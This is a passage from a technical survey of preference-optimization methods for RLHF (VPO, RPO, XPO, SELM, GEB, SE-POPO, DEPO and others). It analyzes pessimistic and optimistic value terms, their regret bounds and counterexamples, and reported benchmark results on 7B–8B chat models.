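Two surveys have since presented VPO as a way to handle uncertainty in RLHF. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) devotes most of its section on human feedback to VPO. The survey describes reward-biased estimation as the motivation, citing Kumar and Becker and the 2020 bandit paper by Liu and colleagues. It reports the √T and 1/√N rates for the two signs but omits the exponential factors, which makes the guarantees look stronger than they are. Its conclusion does warn that reinforcement learning algorithms in general often rest on idealized assumptions when they have strong guarantees, and that practitioners may do better with other methods.

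Chen and colleagues cite the same two precursors in their November 2026 monograph. They state the online theorem with its exponential factor, note that a fixed calibration policy can hinder exploration, and present Li and Yan's changes as an improvement. They do not develop the offline version.

The sources that agree about this ancestry are not fully independent. Yuejie Chi co-wrote the VPO paper and both surveys, and Li and Yan are co-authors on the 2026 monograph. The surveys also don't say that Kumar and Becker's convergence theorem extends to preferences. They credit the 1982 paper with the idea of favoring models with a higher predicted return, and take the guarantees from the 2024 analysis.

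## Regularized preference optimization: value as a penalty on fixed data

Liu and colleagues proposed regularized preference optimization (RPO) in May 2024, the same month as VPO. RPO is meant only for fixed preference data, and its loss has the same form as VPO's with the negative sign. It addresses overoptimization. When developers train a language model against a reward model fitted to limited data, the language model tends to drift toward responses that the reward model overrates. The real quality of its responses then falls while their measured reward keeps rising.

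### Two biases with different causes

Suppose a prompt has ten possible responses, all with a true reward of 0, and a learner has one estimate of each reward with an independent standard normal error. Each estimate is unbiased, but a learner who picks the response with the highest estimate overestimates its reward by about 1.54 on average. With 100 responses the average overestimate is 2.51, and with 1,000 it is 3.24.

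The mistake matters once a better response is available. If there is an eleventh response whose reward the learner knows to be exactly 1, then in 82% of cases at least one of the other ten has an estimate above 1, and the learner picks a worthless response over a good one. Subtracting two standard errors from each uncertain estimate reduces the frequency of this error to 1.3%.

If the learner could instead keep trying whichever response looked best, the errors that last would be underestimates, as in Kumar and Becker's inequality, because the learner corrects its estimates only for the responses it tries. With a fixed dataset, the overestimate comes from taking a maximum over noisy estimates, even if the data cover all ten responses equally well. A bonus for high value counters the underestimates but would make the overestimates worse, so with fixed data the bonus has to become a penalty.

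The optimal value J* is a natural target for the penalty. The value of any fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so reward errors that average zero don't change it on average. But they raise J* on average because it is a maximum over policies.

### Pessimism before RLHF

Liu and colleagues relate RPO to earlier work on pessimism in offline reinforcement learning. In 2021, Uehara and Sun proposed choosing the policy with the highest worst-case value over a confidence set of models. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues applied pessimism to human preferences, for rewards that are linear in known features. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) report in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, need data covering every policy the learner might end up with. The pessimistic algorithm of Zhu and colleagues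 needs data covering only the policy it has to match.

Also in 2023, Zhan and colleagues extended the confidence-set approach to general classes of reward functions and defined the coverage measure used in RPO's theorem. They also mentioned a worst-case objective similar to RPO's, but did not work out how much data it needs. None of these methods was practical for language models.

The RPO paper cites neither Kumar and Becker (1982) nor any later paper on reward-biased maximum likelihood estimation. This is a little surprising, since four of its authors also wrote the MEX paper, which discusses Kumar and Becker's method. RPO cites MEX only once, for a probability inequality in the proof of a lemma. Mei and colleagues draw the link to reward-biased estimation by interpreting RPO as VPO with a different calibration policy.

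### The objective and the loss

RPO starts from a worst-case problem. With the calibrated value from the previous section and a baseline policy in place of the calibration policy, it is

$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\eta\,J(r,\pi;\pi_{\text{base}})+\tfrac1N L(r)\Big\}.$$

For each policy, the inner minimization picks out a reward function that fits the comparisons well but gives the policy little advantage over the baseline. The learner then chooses the policy with the best worst case.

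Exchanging the minimum and the maximum turns the inner problem into J*, so the reward function now minimizes L/N + ηJ*, which is the general form with s = −1 and α = ηN. The exchange is valid under a convexity condition: for any two reward functions in the class and any weights, the class must contain a third whose objective is no higher than the weighted average of theirs, whatever the policy. Writing J* in terms of the policy, as in VPO, then gives the loss in one step:

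$$L_{\text{RPO}}(\pi)=\tfrac1N L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log\pi(y|x)\big].$$

The second term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues use the dataset's preferred responses as the baseline. DPO already computes the probabilities of these responses, so the extra term adds no computation. Liu and colleagues also point out that adjusting β in DPO only changes how strongly each comparison counts, whereas the imitation term changes the direction of the update.

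The RPO paper's example has three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a dataset with a single comparison, in which a beat b. The DPO loss again leaves the probability of the untested response c open, so c may end up with a probability of one half, while RPO puts all the probability on a.

The example assumes that the better response won the comparison. With these rewards, b would win 38% of such comparisons, and RPO would then always answer b. It would earn a reward of 0.5, less than the average of 0.675 that the reference policy earns with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. Imitating the preferred responses protects against untested answers but not against wrong labels.

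### An opponent who chooses the reward

The worst-case problem resembles a game between the learner, who picks a policy, and an opponent, who picks the reward function. Mei and colleagues prove that the pessimistic VPO solution is an equilibrium of this game. For every policy π and every reward function r,

$$L(\hat r)+\alpha J(\hat r,\pi)\;\le\;L(\hat r)+\alpha J(\hat r,\hat\pi)\;\le\;L(r)+\alpha J(r,\hat\pi).$$

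By the left inequality, $\hat\pi$ is the best policy against $\hat r$. By the right one, no other reward function gives a lower total of misfit and weighted value for $\hat\pi$. A point with both properties is called a saddle point. It follows that $\hat\pi$ also solves

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{J(r,\pi)+\tfrac1\alpha L(r)\Big\}.$$

The opponent may choose any reward function but incurs a penalty of 1/α for each unit of log-likelihood it gives up. A larger α lowers the penalty for implausible bad scenarios, so the learner becomes more cautious.

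In the three-response example for VPO, where nobody had compared c with anything, the reward of c enters the calibrated value multiplied by

$$p_c-\pi_{\text{cal}}(c),$$

and no comparison constrains that reward. The opponent can exploit any difference between the two probabilities, so the learner has to give c exactly its calibration probability. The method is therefore cautious about falling behind the baseline, which can differ from being cautious about untested answers.

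### A bound on the suboptimality gap

Liu and colleagues compare the learned policy with any policy π* that the data cover. To define coverage, let r° be the true reward and let

$$e_r(x,y,y')=\big[r^\circ(x,y)-r^\circ(x,y')\big]-\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]$$

be the error that r makes about the difference between two responses. The coverage coefficient is

$$C=\sup_r\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi^*,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e_r(x,y,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[e_r(x,y,y')^2\big]}},$$

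or zero if this is negative. It measures how much a reward function can misjudge π* relative to the baseline when it makes only small errors on the kinds of pairs in the dataset. If all comparisons are between a and b, π* always answers a, and the baseline gives a and b equally often, then C is ½. If π* sometimes answers c, a reward function can be right about every pair in the data and wrong about c, so C is infinite. Features shared between responses can make it finite again, because what people say about a and b then constrains the reward of c.

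The proof has three steps. Write m(π) for the worst-case score of a policy, the minimum over r of J(r, π) + L(r)/α. The learner maximizes this score, so

$$m(\hat\pi)\ge m(\pi^*).$$

The true reward is one of the opponent's options, which gives

$$m(\hat\pi)\le J(r^\circ,\hat\pi)+\tfrac1\alpha L(r^\circ).$$

Combining the two inequalities bounds the gap in KL-regularized value:

$$J(r^\circ,\pi^*)-J(r^\circ,\hat\pi)\le\max_r\Big\{J(r^\circ,\pi^*)-J(r,\pi^*)+\tfrac1\alpha\big[L(r^\circ)-L(r)\big]\Big\}.$$

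The learned policy no longer appears on the right-hand side, so the data have to cover π* but need not cover the learned policy.

The last step relates both terms on the right to the error of r on the data. Let D be the square root of the average squared error, Λ the logarithm of the number of sufficiently different reward functions divided by δ, and κ a lower bound on the slope of the logistic curve. By the definition of C, the difference in value is at most CD. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference in fit is at most 3Λ − 2κ²ND² for every r, since a reward function with large errors fits badly once N is large. Maximizing over D, and adding a KL term because Liu and colleagues measure the gap in plain expected reward, gives

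$$\text{Gap}\le\frac{\alpha C^2}{8\kappa^2N}+\frac{3\Lambda}{\alpha}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\text{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A strong penalty makes the first term large, because it undervalues π*. A weak penalty makes the second large, because it lets through reward functions that overrate the learned policy. The theorem sets β = 1/√N and

$$\eta=\kappa\sqrt{\frac{24\Lambda}{N}},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad\alpha=\eta N=\kappa\sqrt{24\Lambda N}.$$

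With α of order √N, every term in the bound is of order 1/√N. This weight would be the best choice if C were 1. In general one would divide it by C, but C depends on the unknown true reward. (The appendix leaves κ out of η, and the bound does not follow with that value.)

If rewards lie between 0 and R, the proof uses κ = 1/(1 + e^R)². With 60,000 comparisons, R = 1, C = 1 and Λ = 100, the weight α is about 870 and the bound is 0.69 plus the KL term. Since rewards range only from 0 to 1, this guarantee is weak.

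Two constants in the proof need correcting. An inequality between two measures of distance is off by a factor of 2, which makes the printed bound slightly too small. The proof's κ is smaller than necessary by a factor of e^R, because the slope of the logistic curve never falls below e^R/(1 + e^R)², and this makes the bound larger than it needs to be. With both corrections and a suitable α, the example's 0.69 becomes 0.36, and the bound grows with the reward range like e^R instead of e^(2R).

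### Zephyr-7B with and without the imitation term

Liu and colleagues tested RPO by repeating the training of two public chat models from the Zephyr series. One starts from a fine-tuned Mistral 7B and uses about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The other starts from a fine-tuned Gemma 7B and uses a smaller mixture of public preference data. In each case, they trained one model with DPO and one with RPO, keeping all other settings the same, and GPT-4 then judged pairs of answers to 150 held-out prompts.

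| | RPO, Mistral | DPO, Mistral | RPO, Gemma | DPO, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the other method (%) | 56.0 | 44.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Win rate against the reference model (%) | 79.0 | 77.3 | 71.7 | 67.3 |
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 7.38 | 7.28 | 7.92 | 7.69 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | 23.28 | 21.15 | 15.51 | 15.36 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw (%) | 21.01 | 17.27 | 13.85 | 13.69 |

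RPO is ahead in every row, mostly by small margins. With 150 judgments, the standard error of a win rate is about 4 percentage points, so neither 56% nor 54% clearly differs from an even split. The AlpacaEval advantage for Gemma is about one question in 805, while the raw win rate for Mistral rose by a more substantial 3.7 points. In separate runs on the Gemma series, RPO solved 49.9% of GSM8K's grade-school math problems, against 45.3% for DPO. The two methods tied at 54.2% on basic Python problems.

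The training plots show a clearer difference. Under DPO, the log-probability of the preferred responses falls steadily, even though training is meant to teach the model that people liked them. It stays notably higher under RPO. Pal and colleagues had designed DPO-Positive to prevent the decline seen under DPO.

Liu and colleagues interpret DPO's decline as a symptom of overoptimization, in which the model overrates a poor answer and that answer takes probability away from the good ones. But the same decline would occur if the model had correctly found a better answer than either response in the pair. RPO's extra term also directly rewards a high probability for the preferred responses, so RPO is almost certain to do well on this measure.

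Like VPO's test on ARC, the experiments don't show whether the gains come from pessimism or from imitating good answers. Other researchers had already added similar imitation terms to preference training, and RPO contributes a theoretical reason for doing so. The theory also allows other baselines that the data cover, such as the initial model's responses. If pessimism explains the improvement, imitating those responses should help too, but the paper reports results only for imitating preferred responses.

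The strength of the penalty is also unclear. The reported η is 0.005, which for 60,000 comparisons gives α = 300, close to √N = 245. At the start of training, the imitation term would then add only 1% to DPO's upward push on the preferred responses. If 0.005 is instead ηβ, the full weight on the imitation loss, then with β = 0.01 the imitation term would double that push, and α would be 30,000.

### When the opponent moves first

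The guarantee applies to the policy with the best worst-case performance. The loss used in practice comes from swapping the order of maximization and minimization, so the learner first picks a single reward function and then the best policy for it. Huang and colleagues show that without convexity, picking the reward function first can fail on data where optimizing for the worst case succeeds.

In the counterexample, one prompt has a safe response worth ½, which the reference policy gives half the time, and two rare responses, d and e, each with reference probability 1/(2n) for a dataset of n comparisons. The class contains only two reward functions. The true reward function makes d worth 1 and e worth 0, and the other swaps these values. With probability at least 6%, neither d nor e appears in the data. Both reward functions then fit equally well and have the same J*, so neither the likelihood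 nor the penalty can separate them. A learner that picks the wrong one will favor e, whose true reward is 0.

The loss averaged over this prompt and a second one is at least 1/16 whenever β is at most 1/(2 log n). RPO's theoretical choice of β = 1/√n is in that range for datasets of at least 100 comparisons. With a larger β, the policy stays too close to the reference, and the loss is at least 0.04/log n, which shrinks far more slowly than 1/√n.

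The worst-case policy avoids this trap because the safe response is worth ½ under both reward functions. Making the reward class convex would also remove the trap, because the class would then include the average of the two functions, under which d and e are both worth ½. That function fits equally well and has a lower J*, so the penalized fit would select it, and the learner would have no reason to prefer e to the safe response.

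Huang and colleagues assume that the learner breaks the tie in the worst possible way, but the result hardly depends on this. Breaking it at random would only halve the probability of failure. If the wrong function made e worth 0.99 instead of 1, its J* would be slightly lower, so the penalty would select it.

The problem is specific to the negative sign. Minimizing L + αJ* guarantees only that

$$J^*(\hat r)\le J^*(r^\circ)+\tfrac1\alpha\big[L(r^\circ)-L(\hat r)\big],$$

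so the value that $\hat r$ promises is not much higher than the best attainable. But $\hat\pi$ may still earn far less than $\hat r$ promises, and ruling that out takes the right-hand inequality of the saddle point. With the positive sign, the corresponding inequality limits the missing optimism, which is exactly what the proof for MEX needs, and no exchange of minimum and maximum is involved.

In RPO's defense, the paper states the convexity condition openly, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case version has a valid guarantee for general reward classes. A language model can also represent far more than two reward functions. If it could represent every bounded reward function, the class would be convex and the counterexample would not apply, but Λ would then be so large that the bound would be too loose to be of much use. The counterexample shows that the theorem does not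 automatically extend to neural networks, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in real training.

### A stronger divergence

Huang and colleagues trace overoptimization to the KL penalty, which they consider too weak. With rewards between 0 and R, the KL-regularized optimum can make a response up to about e^(R/β) times as likely as under the reference policy. For R = 1 and β = 0.1 that is a factor of 22,000. They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which depends on

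$$C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

This lowers the largest possible factor to roughly 1 + R/β, or 11 in the example. If a reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference policy's responses, then by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality its average error on the responses of π is at most ε√C_π. The penalty therefore also grows with the reward model's possible error on the new policy's responses.

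The resulting algorithm, χPO, makes a one-line change to DPO, replacing log(π/π_ref) in the loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref), and also limits extreme values. For a suitable β, the gap is of order √(C_π*/n) without any convexity condition. The bound still contains a factor of e^(2R), and the best β depends on the unknown coverage of π*, much like the best α in RPO.

RPO's theory has one advantage here, because C_π compares the probabilities of individual responses and so cannot account for features that responses share. Huang and colleagues concede that some rival methods have guarantees with tighter measures of coverage, and that χPO does not seem able to match them. Their experiments compare χPO with DPO on summarization and do not include RPO.

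### Pessimism without a KL penalty

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) make the opposite complaint in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, arguing that RPO is too cautious because it combines a pessimistic reward with a KL penalty. Both complaints can be right, because the KL penalty does not depend on how much evidence there is about a response. It may be too strict for a well-tested response and too lenient for an untested one.

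Their method, PET, fine-tunes the reward model itself. It relies on rejection sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and a reward model picks the best. Let π_r be the policy that results when r does the picking. PET minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]+\beta L(r),$$

where β now weights the likelihood term. Dividing by β gives the familiar penalized fit with s = −1 and α = 1/β, except that the value is the best that rejection sampling can achieve and includes no KL term. The search for an optimal policy becomes trivial, because picking the response with the highest r is by definition the best way to pick according to r. After this step, developers can optimize a policy against the adjusted reward model without further restraint.

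On the TL;DR summarization data, summaries chosen by rejection sampling with the adjusted reward model beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0% with the ordinary reward model. Xu and colleagues also ran PPO against the adjusted rewards with no KL penalty. The resulting policy moved far from the reference policy but still performed about as well as, or better than, DPO, RPO and χPO. On a set of film reviews for which the true reward is known, the policy achieved significantly higher true reward than the baselines. These results support the view that distance from the reference policy is a poor measure of risk.

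The theoretical case against RPO's KL term is weaker. Xu and colleagues obtain a tighter bound by leaving the term out, but the term adds only KL(π*‖π_ref)/√N to the bound in RPO's theorem. In the example with 60,000 comparisons, even a divergence of 10 would add 0.04 to a bound of 0.69. The term matters more in practice, where developers often choose a larger β than the value in the theorem.

PET also restrains the policy to some extent. Picking the best of n samples can make a response at most n times as likely as before, so during fine-tuning the opponent faces only policies fairly close to the original model. The guarantee covers rejection sampling but not the unrestrained PPO run. PET also picks a single reward function before optimizing the policy, so the convexity objection applies to it too.

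## Value as a bonus when preferences are collected during training

With fixed data, nothing corrects an overestimate, so the value term has to be a penalty. When developers collect new comparisons during training, the new data can correct the estimates, but only for responses that the model gives. The simplest such method is online DPO. Like online VPO, it compares pairs of the current model's own answers, but it has no value term. This makes it another case of certainty equivalence, so one would expect it to get stuck in the same way as the controllers of the 1970s.

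### A good answer that never comes up

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that it can. Their example has one prompt and two responses. Response a has a reward of 1 and response b has a reward of ½, but the reference policy gives a only with probability $\varepsilon=e^{-1/(8\beta)}$, which is about 1 in 268,000 for β = 0.01.

Training starts from the reference policy, so the first pair is almost certainly two copies of b. Every reward function gives each copy a probability of 1/2 of being preferred. The DPO loss is therefore log 2 for every policy, so its gradient is zero and the policy doesn't change. With probability 37%, this continues for 134,000 rounds, and the KL-regularized value stays 0.375 below the optimum throughout.

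The example requires a small β. Switching to a incurs a KL penalty of about β log(1/ε), which is 1/8 here, so a very rare answer is worth adopting only if β is small. With β = 0.05, the trap is guaranteed to last about six rounds, and the theorem does not cover β above 0.087.

The table compares this with the learner that stopped pulling arm 2 of two slot machines after bad luck in the trial pulls.

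| | Two slot machines, maximum likelihood | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected option | arm 2 | response a |
| New data | payouts of arm 1, equally probable under both models | b against b, a coin flip under every reward function |
| Why the estimate stays | the early evidence still favors the wrong model | all policies fit equally well, and training starts at the wrong one |
| Direction of the error | optimal value too low | optimal value too low |
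| Duration | forever | until the policy happens to give a |

So the lock-in carries over, with two differences. It lasts extremely long but isn't permanent, because a language model gives every response some probability. And the wrong policy persists because of a tie rather than misleading evidence. A learner that broke the tie at random would soon try *a*, but gradient descent from the reference policy doesn't break it at random.

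### Exploratory Preference Optimization

The remedy in Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) is one extra term in the loss. After t rounds the learner minimizes

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+a\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i|x_i),\qquad \tilde y_i\sim\pi_{\text{ref}},$$

where a > 0 is a weight. This is VPO's loss with the positive sign and the reference policy as the calibration policy. The sum is about t times an average over reference responses, so the weight in the common objective is α = at/β. In the example, the better policy gives b with probability $e^{-37.5}$, so any positive a makes it the preferred policy after a single comparison.

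XPO also changes the data by sampling one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. VPO samples both from the current policy, so an overestimate can persist. XPO compares the two policies whose estimated difference in reward the value term inflates, so acting on an overestimate produces evidence against it, as in Kumar and Becker's method. Xie and colleagues note that sampling both responses from the current policy can make exploration fail when β is small, even if the reference policy has good coverage.

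Let R be the range of the true rewards, and suppose every candidate policy satisfies |log(π/π_ref)| ≤ V/β. With high probability, the best of the T + 1 policies has a gap of at most order

$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2T}{T}},$$

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The weight a in the theorem is proportional to β/√T, so α grows in proportion to t and reaches order √T at the end, as in feel-good Thompson sampling.

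The quantity C_cov is called coverability. For a single prompt it is

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\min_\mu\,\max_{\pi,\,y}\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

Coverability, C_cov, measures how well the best possible data distribution μ could cover all the candidate policies at once. In the example, an equal mixture of the two candidate policies covers both within a factor of 2, so C_cov is at most 2. The same ratio measured against the reference policy alone is about 268,000. The bound therefore has no factor like VPO's $e^{C/\beta}$. But coverability can be as large as the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text, so the guarantee is useful only if the candidate policies overlap enough to keep coverability far smaller.

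XPO's proof, like MEX's, splits the gap into missing optimism and prediction error. XPO cites MEX but not Kumar and Becker.

The language-model experiment departs from the theorem in several ways. It used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three rounds of training, and drew both responses from the current policy. The weight a was 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third. At the start of training with β = 0.1, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the log-probability of a preferred response is about 5,000 times as large as the bonus's. After three rounds, XPO had a length-controlled win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 27.3% for the same procedure without a bonus. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, XPO scored 27.2% against 24.9%. It was behind on both after the first round. Xie and colleagues warn that runs with different random seeds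 can differ by 3 or 4 points, so these results are weak evidence for the bonus.

### Self-Exploring Language Models

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, reached nearly the same loss in the same month. Four of them had also worked on MEX. Their method, SELM, starts from a reward model with a bonus for the highest reward it assigns to any response. They then measure that reward relative to the reference policy's responses and subtract a KL penalty. This turns the bonus into VPO's calibrated value, with the reference policy as the calibration policy:

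$$\min_r\big\{L(r)-\alpha\,J^*(r;\pi_{\text{ref}})\big\}.$$

The loss is therefore again L_DPO + αβ E[log π], where L_DPO is averaged over the data and the expectation is over reference responses. In practice, the latest trained model becomes the reference policy after every round, and the calibration policy changes with it.

Zhang and colleagues argue that SELM steers the model toward promising responses, whereas DPO favors unfamiliar ones indiscriminately. Their theorem says that the bonus lowers the probability of responses from the policy that *minimizes* the model's implicit reward $\hat r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, with a KL penalty for leaving π. But that policy is proportional to

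$$\pi\,e^{-\hat r/\beta}=\pi\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}=\pi_{\text{ref}}.$$

The theorem therefore only restates that the bonus makes the reference policy's responses less likely. Any selectivity has to come from the comparisons.

A later version of the paper uses Xie and colleagues' technique to add a regret bound of order √T for a theoretical variant of the algorithm that is closer to XPO. The bound's exponential factor depends on the largest value of |log(π/π_ref)|, which is a reward divided by β, so the bound is much weaker than XPO's when β is small.

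In the experiments, the model wrote one new response to each UltraFeedback prompt. PairRM ranked it together with the two responses already in the dataset, and the best and worst of the three became the training pair. Starting from Zephyr-7B-SFT, SELM had a length-controlled win rate of 24.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds, compared with 22.2% for iterative DPO, but it had no lead after the first or second round. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the corresponding final win rates were 34.7% and 33.2%. SELM behaved much like DPO when the bonus had a weight of 0.0001, and a large weight made it less effective.

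The VPO paper takes its iterative DPO baseline from these runs. The two papers also report identical second-round scores for SELM and VPO, 21.84% length-controlled and 18.78% raw, so the results may not be fully independent. The evidence is from 2024 and concerns small models, and the gains are about two points or less.

### A bonus that cancels out

Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that the theory behind these bonuses produces no exploration. The optimal KL-regularized value J* is the average of β log Z, where Z is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ over all responses. They then write the reward in terms of the policy, as DPO does, with r = β log(π/π_ref). This makes Z the total probability of all responses under π, which is 1, so log Z is 0. The bonus therefore vanishes, leaving the ordinary DPO loss.

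The algebra is correct but depends on the zero point of the reward. The full expression for the reward is β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. Dropping the second term sets J* to zero for every reward function, so a bonus on J* cannot favor one over another. VPO avoids this by fixing the average reward under a calibration policy, and SELM avoids it by subtracting the reward of reference responses. XPO's theorem applies directly to the log-probability term.

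Li and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that all three methods avoid the cancellation in practice. They object that VPO assumes a calibration policy with an average reward of zero and then substitutes rejected responses, which lack that property. However, the condition restricts the reward functions, and shifting the rewards can always satisfy it. The real mismatch is that the rejected responses change during training. The objection therefore doesn't invalidate the earlier guarantees, but it shows that calibration is indispensable.

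The uncalibrated bonus is a bigger problem with other divergences. With the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy instead of the learned one, the bonus becomes the average of log(π/π_ref) over reference responses. This average is largest when π equals π_ref, so the bonus pulls the model back toward the reference policy. Li and colleagues prove the same result for a broad family of divergences.

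They propose a different test for optimism: the bonus should push a response's probability up more strongly the rarer that response is under the sampling policy, for which they use π_ref. Their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) is

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u f'(u)-f(u)\big],$$

where f defines the divergence and u can be any sufficiently large, decreasing function of π(y|x). For the usual KL penalty this reduces to the average of u, apart from constants. Choosing u = 1 − log π gives the bonus of XPO and SELM, and the new variants use 2 − π, 1/π and an inverse hyperbolic tangent.

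This correction departs from Kumar and Becker's method. With −log π, the bonus is the optimal value of the fitted reward function, calibrated on the reference policy. The other choices reward rarity but don't reflect how much reward the model could get under that function. Li and colleagues prove that GEB passes their test, but this result is not a regret bound.

In the main experiment, a reward model judged responses to held-out UltraFeedback prompts after three rounds of training. The table shows win rates against the starting model with the usual KL penalty.

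| | Mistral 7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| Uncalibrated bonus | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| GEB with 2 − π | 81.0 | 74.3 |
| GEB with 1/π | 80.0 | 74.8 |
| GEB with arctanh | 79.7 | 75.0 |

The uncalibrated bonus scored the same as DPO because the two losses are identical. With the other divergences, it did worse than DPO in three of four cases. GEB beat the best earlier bonus by 1.3 points on Mistral and 0.8 on Llama. Both margins are smaller than the difference between XPO and SELM, which Li and colleagues say use the same bonus formula and which rank in opposite order on the two models. In five repeated runs, most of GEB's gains over DPO were statistically significant.

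In a second experiment, which targeted rare answers directly, Li and colleagues started with about 17,000 math problems, removed those that Qwen2.5-7B solved within two attempts, and trained on the remaining 12,000. They then measured how often at least one of 16 attempts at a test problem was correct. DPO reached 57.8% on OlympiadBench and 23.2% on AIME 2025, while the best GEB variant reached 65.8% and 29.5%. These gains are the largest from any bonus discussed here and appear where the theory predicts them. But the comparison leaves out XPO, SELM and VPO, so it supports exploration bonuses in general more than GEB's particular formulas.

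### Why a wide reward range is expensive

XPO avoids one exponential factor but keeps another, $e^{2R}$. As in VPO's bound, this factor comes from comparisons that one response almost always wins. Suppose the reference policy's typical response has a reward of 0 and two better responses have rewards of 8 and 10. Both beat the reference response almost every time, so distinguishing them takes thousands of comparisons, but when they are compared directly, the better one wins 88% of the time. XPO always measures its advantage against the reference policy, so learning slows as the policy improves.

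Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, saw this effect in an experiment with DPO. When both responses came from the current policy, the average reward rose from −3.35 to −0.02 between the second and third rounds. When one came from the reference policy, it rose only from −4.09 to −2.63. (The printed table swaps the two third-round rewards, as the paper's main results show.)

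Xie and colleagues considered the exponential dependence intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues, SE-POPO, removes it with two changes. First, the value term becomes a win rate:

$$\hat r=\arg\min_r\Big\{L(r)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_r,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{sam}}}\big[\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big]\Big\},$$

where π_r is the optimal policy for r and π_sam is the sampler, the policy that writes the second response. The learner is now optimistic about how often it could beat the sampler. Because a win rate cannot exceed 1, a reward function gains almost nothing by claiming that an untested answer is worth 100 instead of 10.

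Second, the sampler stays fixed for an interval, and then the learner's current policy replaces it. If the sampler is far below the optimum, the optimal policy would beat it almost every time. A learner with nearly the same win rate must then exceed the sampler's reward by at least a constant. After about R intervals, the sampler is close enough to the best responses for comparisons to be informative. Once no response has a reward more than 1 above the sampler's, the learner's shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win rate.

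The number of comparisons needed for a gap of ε is then of order

$$\frac{d\,R^7\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and |𝓡| the number of candidate reward functions. XPO's bound contains $e^{4R}$ in the same place. For R = 4 the two factors are about 16,000 and 8.9 million, and for R = 10 they are 10⁷ and 2 × 10¹⁷. The theorem assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features, which Bradley-Terry probabilities generally are not, but an appendix extends it to broader classes. It also requires a very small β and an optimal policy that is not too far from the reference policy in KL divergence.

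The exact bonus requires fresh responses from the policy at every training step, which Chen and colleagues found too slow, so they train with a simpler bonus, the average of σ(−β log(π/π_ref)) over the sampler's responses. Near the start of training, the gradient of this bonus is a quarter of the gradient of −β log π. The practical method is therefore close to the common objective with the sampler as the calibration policy, except that its bonus levels off.

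On Llama 3 8B, SE-POPO scored 40.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds, compared with 38.2% for XPO and 36.1% for DPO. Under the reward model used in training, SE-POPO led XPO by only 0.3 points on held-out prompts. SE-POPO's answers were about 4% longer than DPO's. Chen and colleagues attribute the extra length to the bonus, which lowers the probability of existing responses and so indirectly favors longer ones.

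### Error bars return

In May 2026, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added an explicit measure of uncertainty. Their method, DEPO, describes each pair of responses by a vector ψ, the difference between the language model's internal representations of the two. It then computes a radius

$$b=\gamma_t\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi},\qquad V=\lambda I+\sum_s\psi_s\psi_s^\top,$$

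and adds it to the reward difference inside SE-POPO's win rate. The radius is large for pairs unlike those in past comparisons. This is the margin of LinUCB, the kind of error bar that reward biasing was supposed to make unnecessary.

DEPO brings little theoretical improvement. Its regret, measured in win rate, is of order √T, but the bound again contains a factor exponential in the reward scale. Adding a diversity condition, which requires the pairs to cover every direction with strength at least γ, does not improve the bound, apart from logarithmic factors. The condition changes the order of the exploration term from $d\sqrt T$ to $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$, but the vectors ψ have length at most 1, so γ is at most 1/d and $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ is at least $d\sqrt T$.

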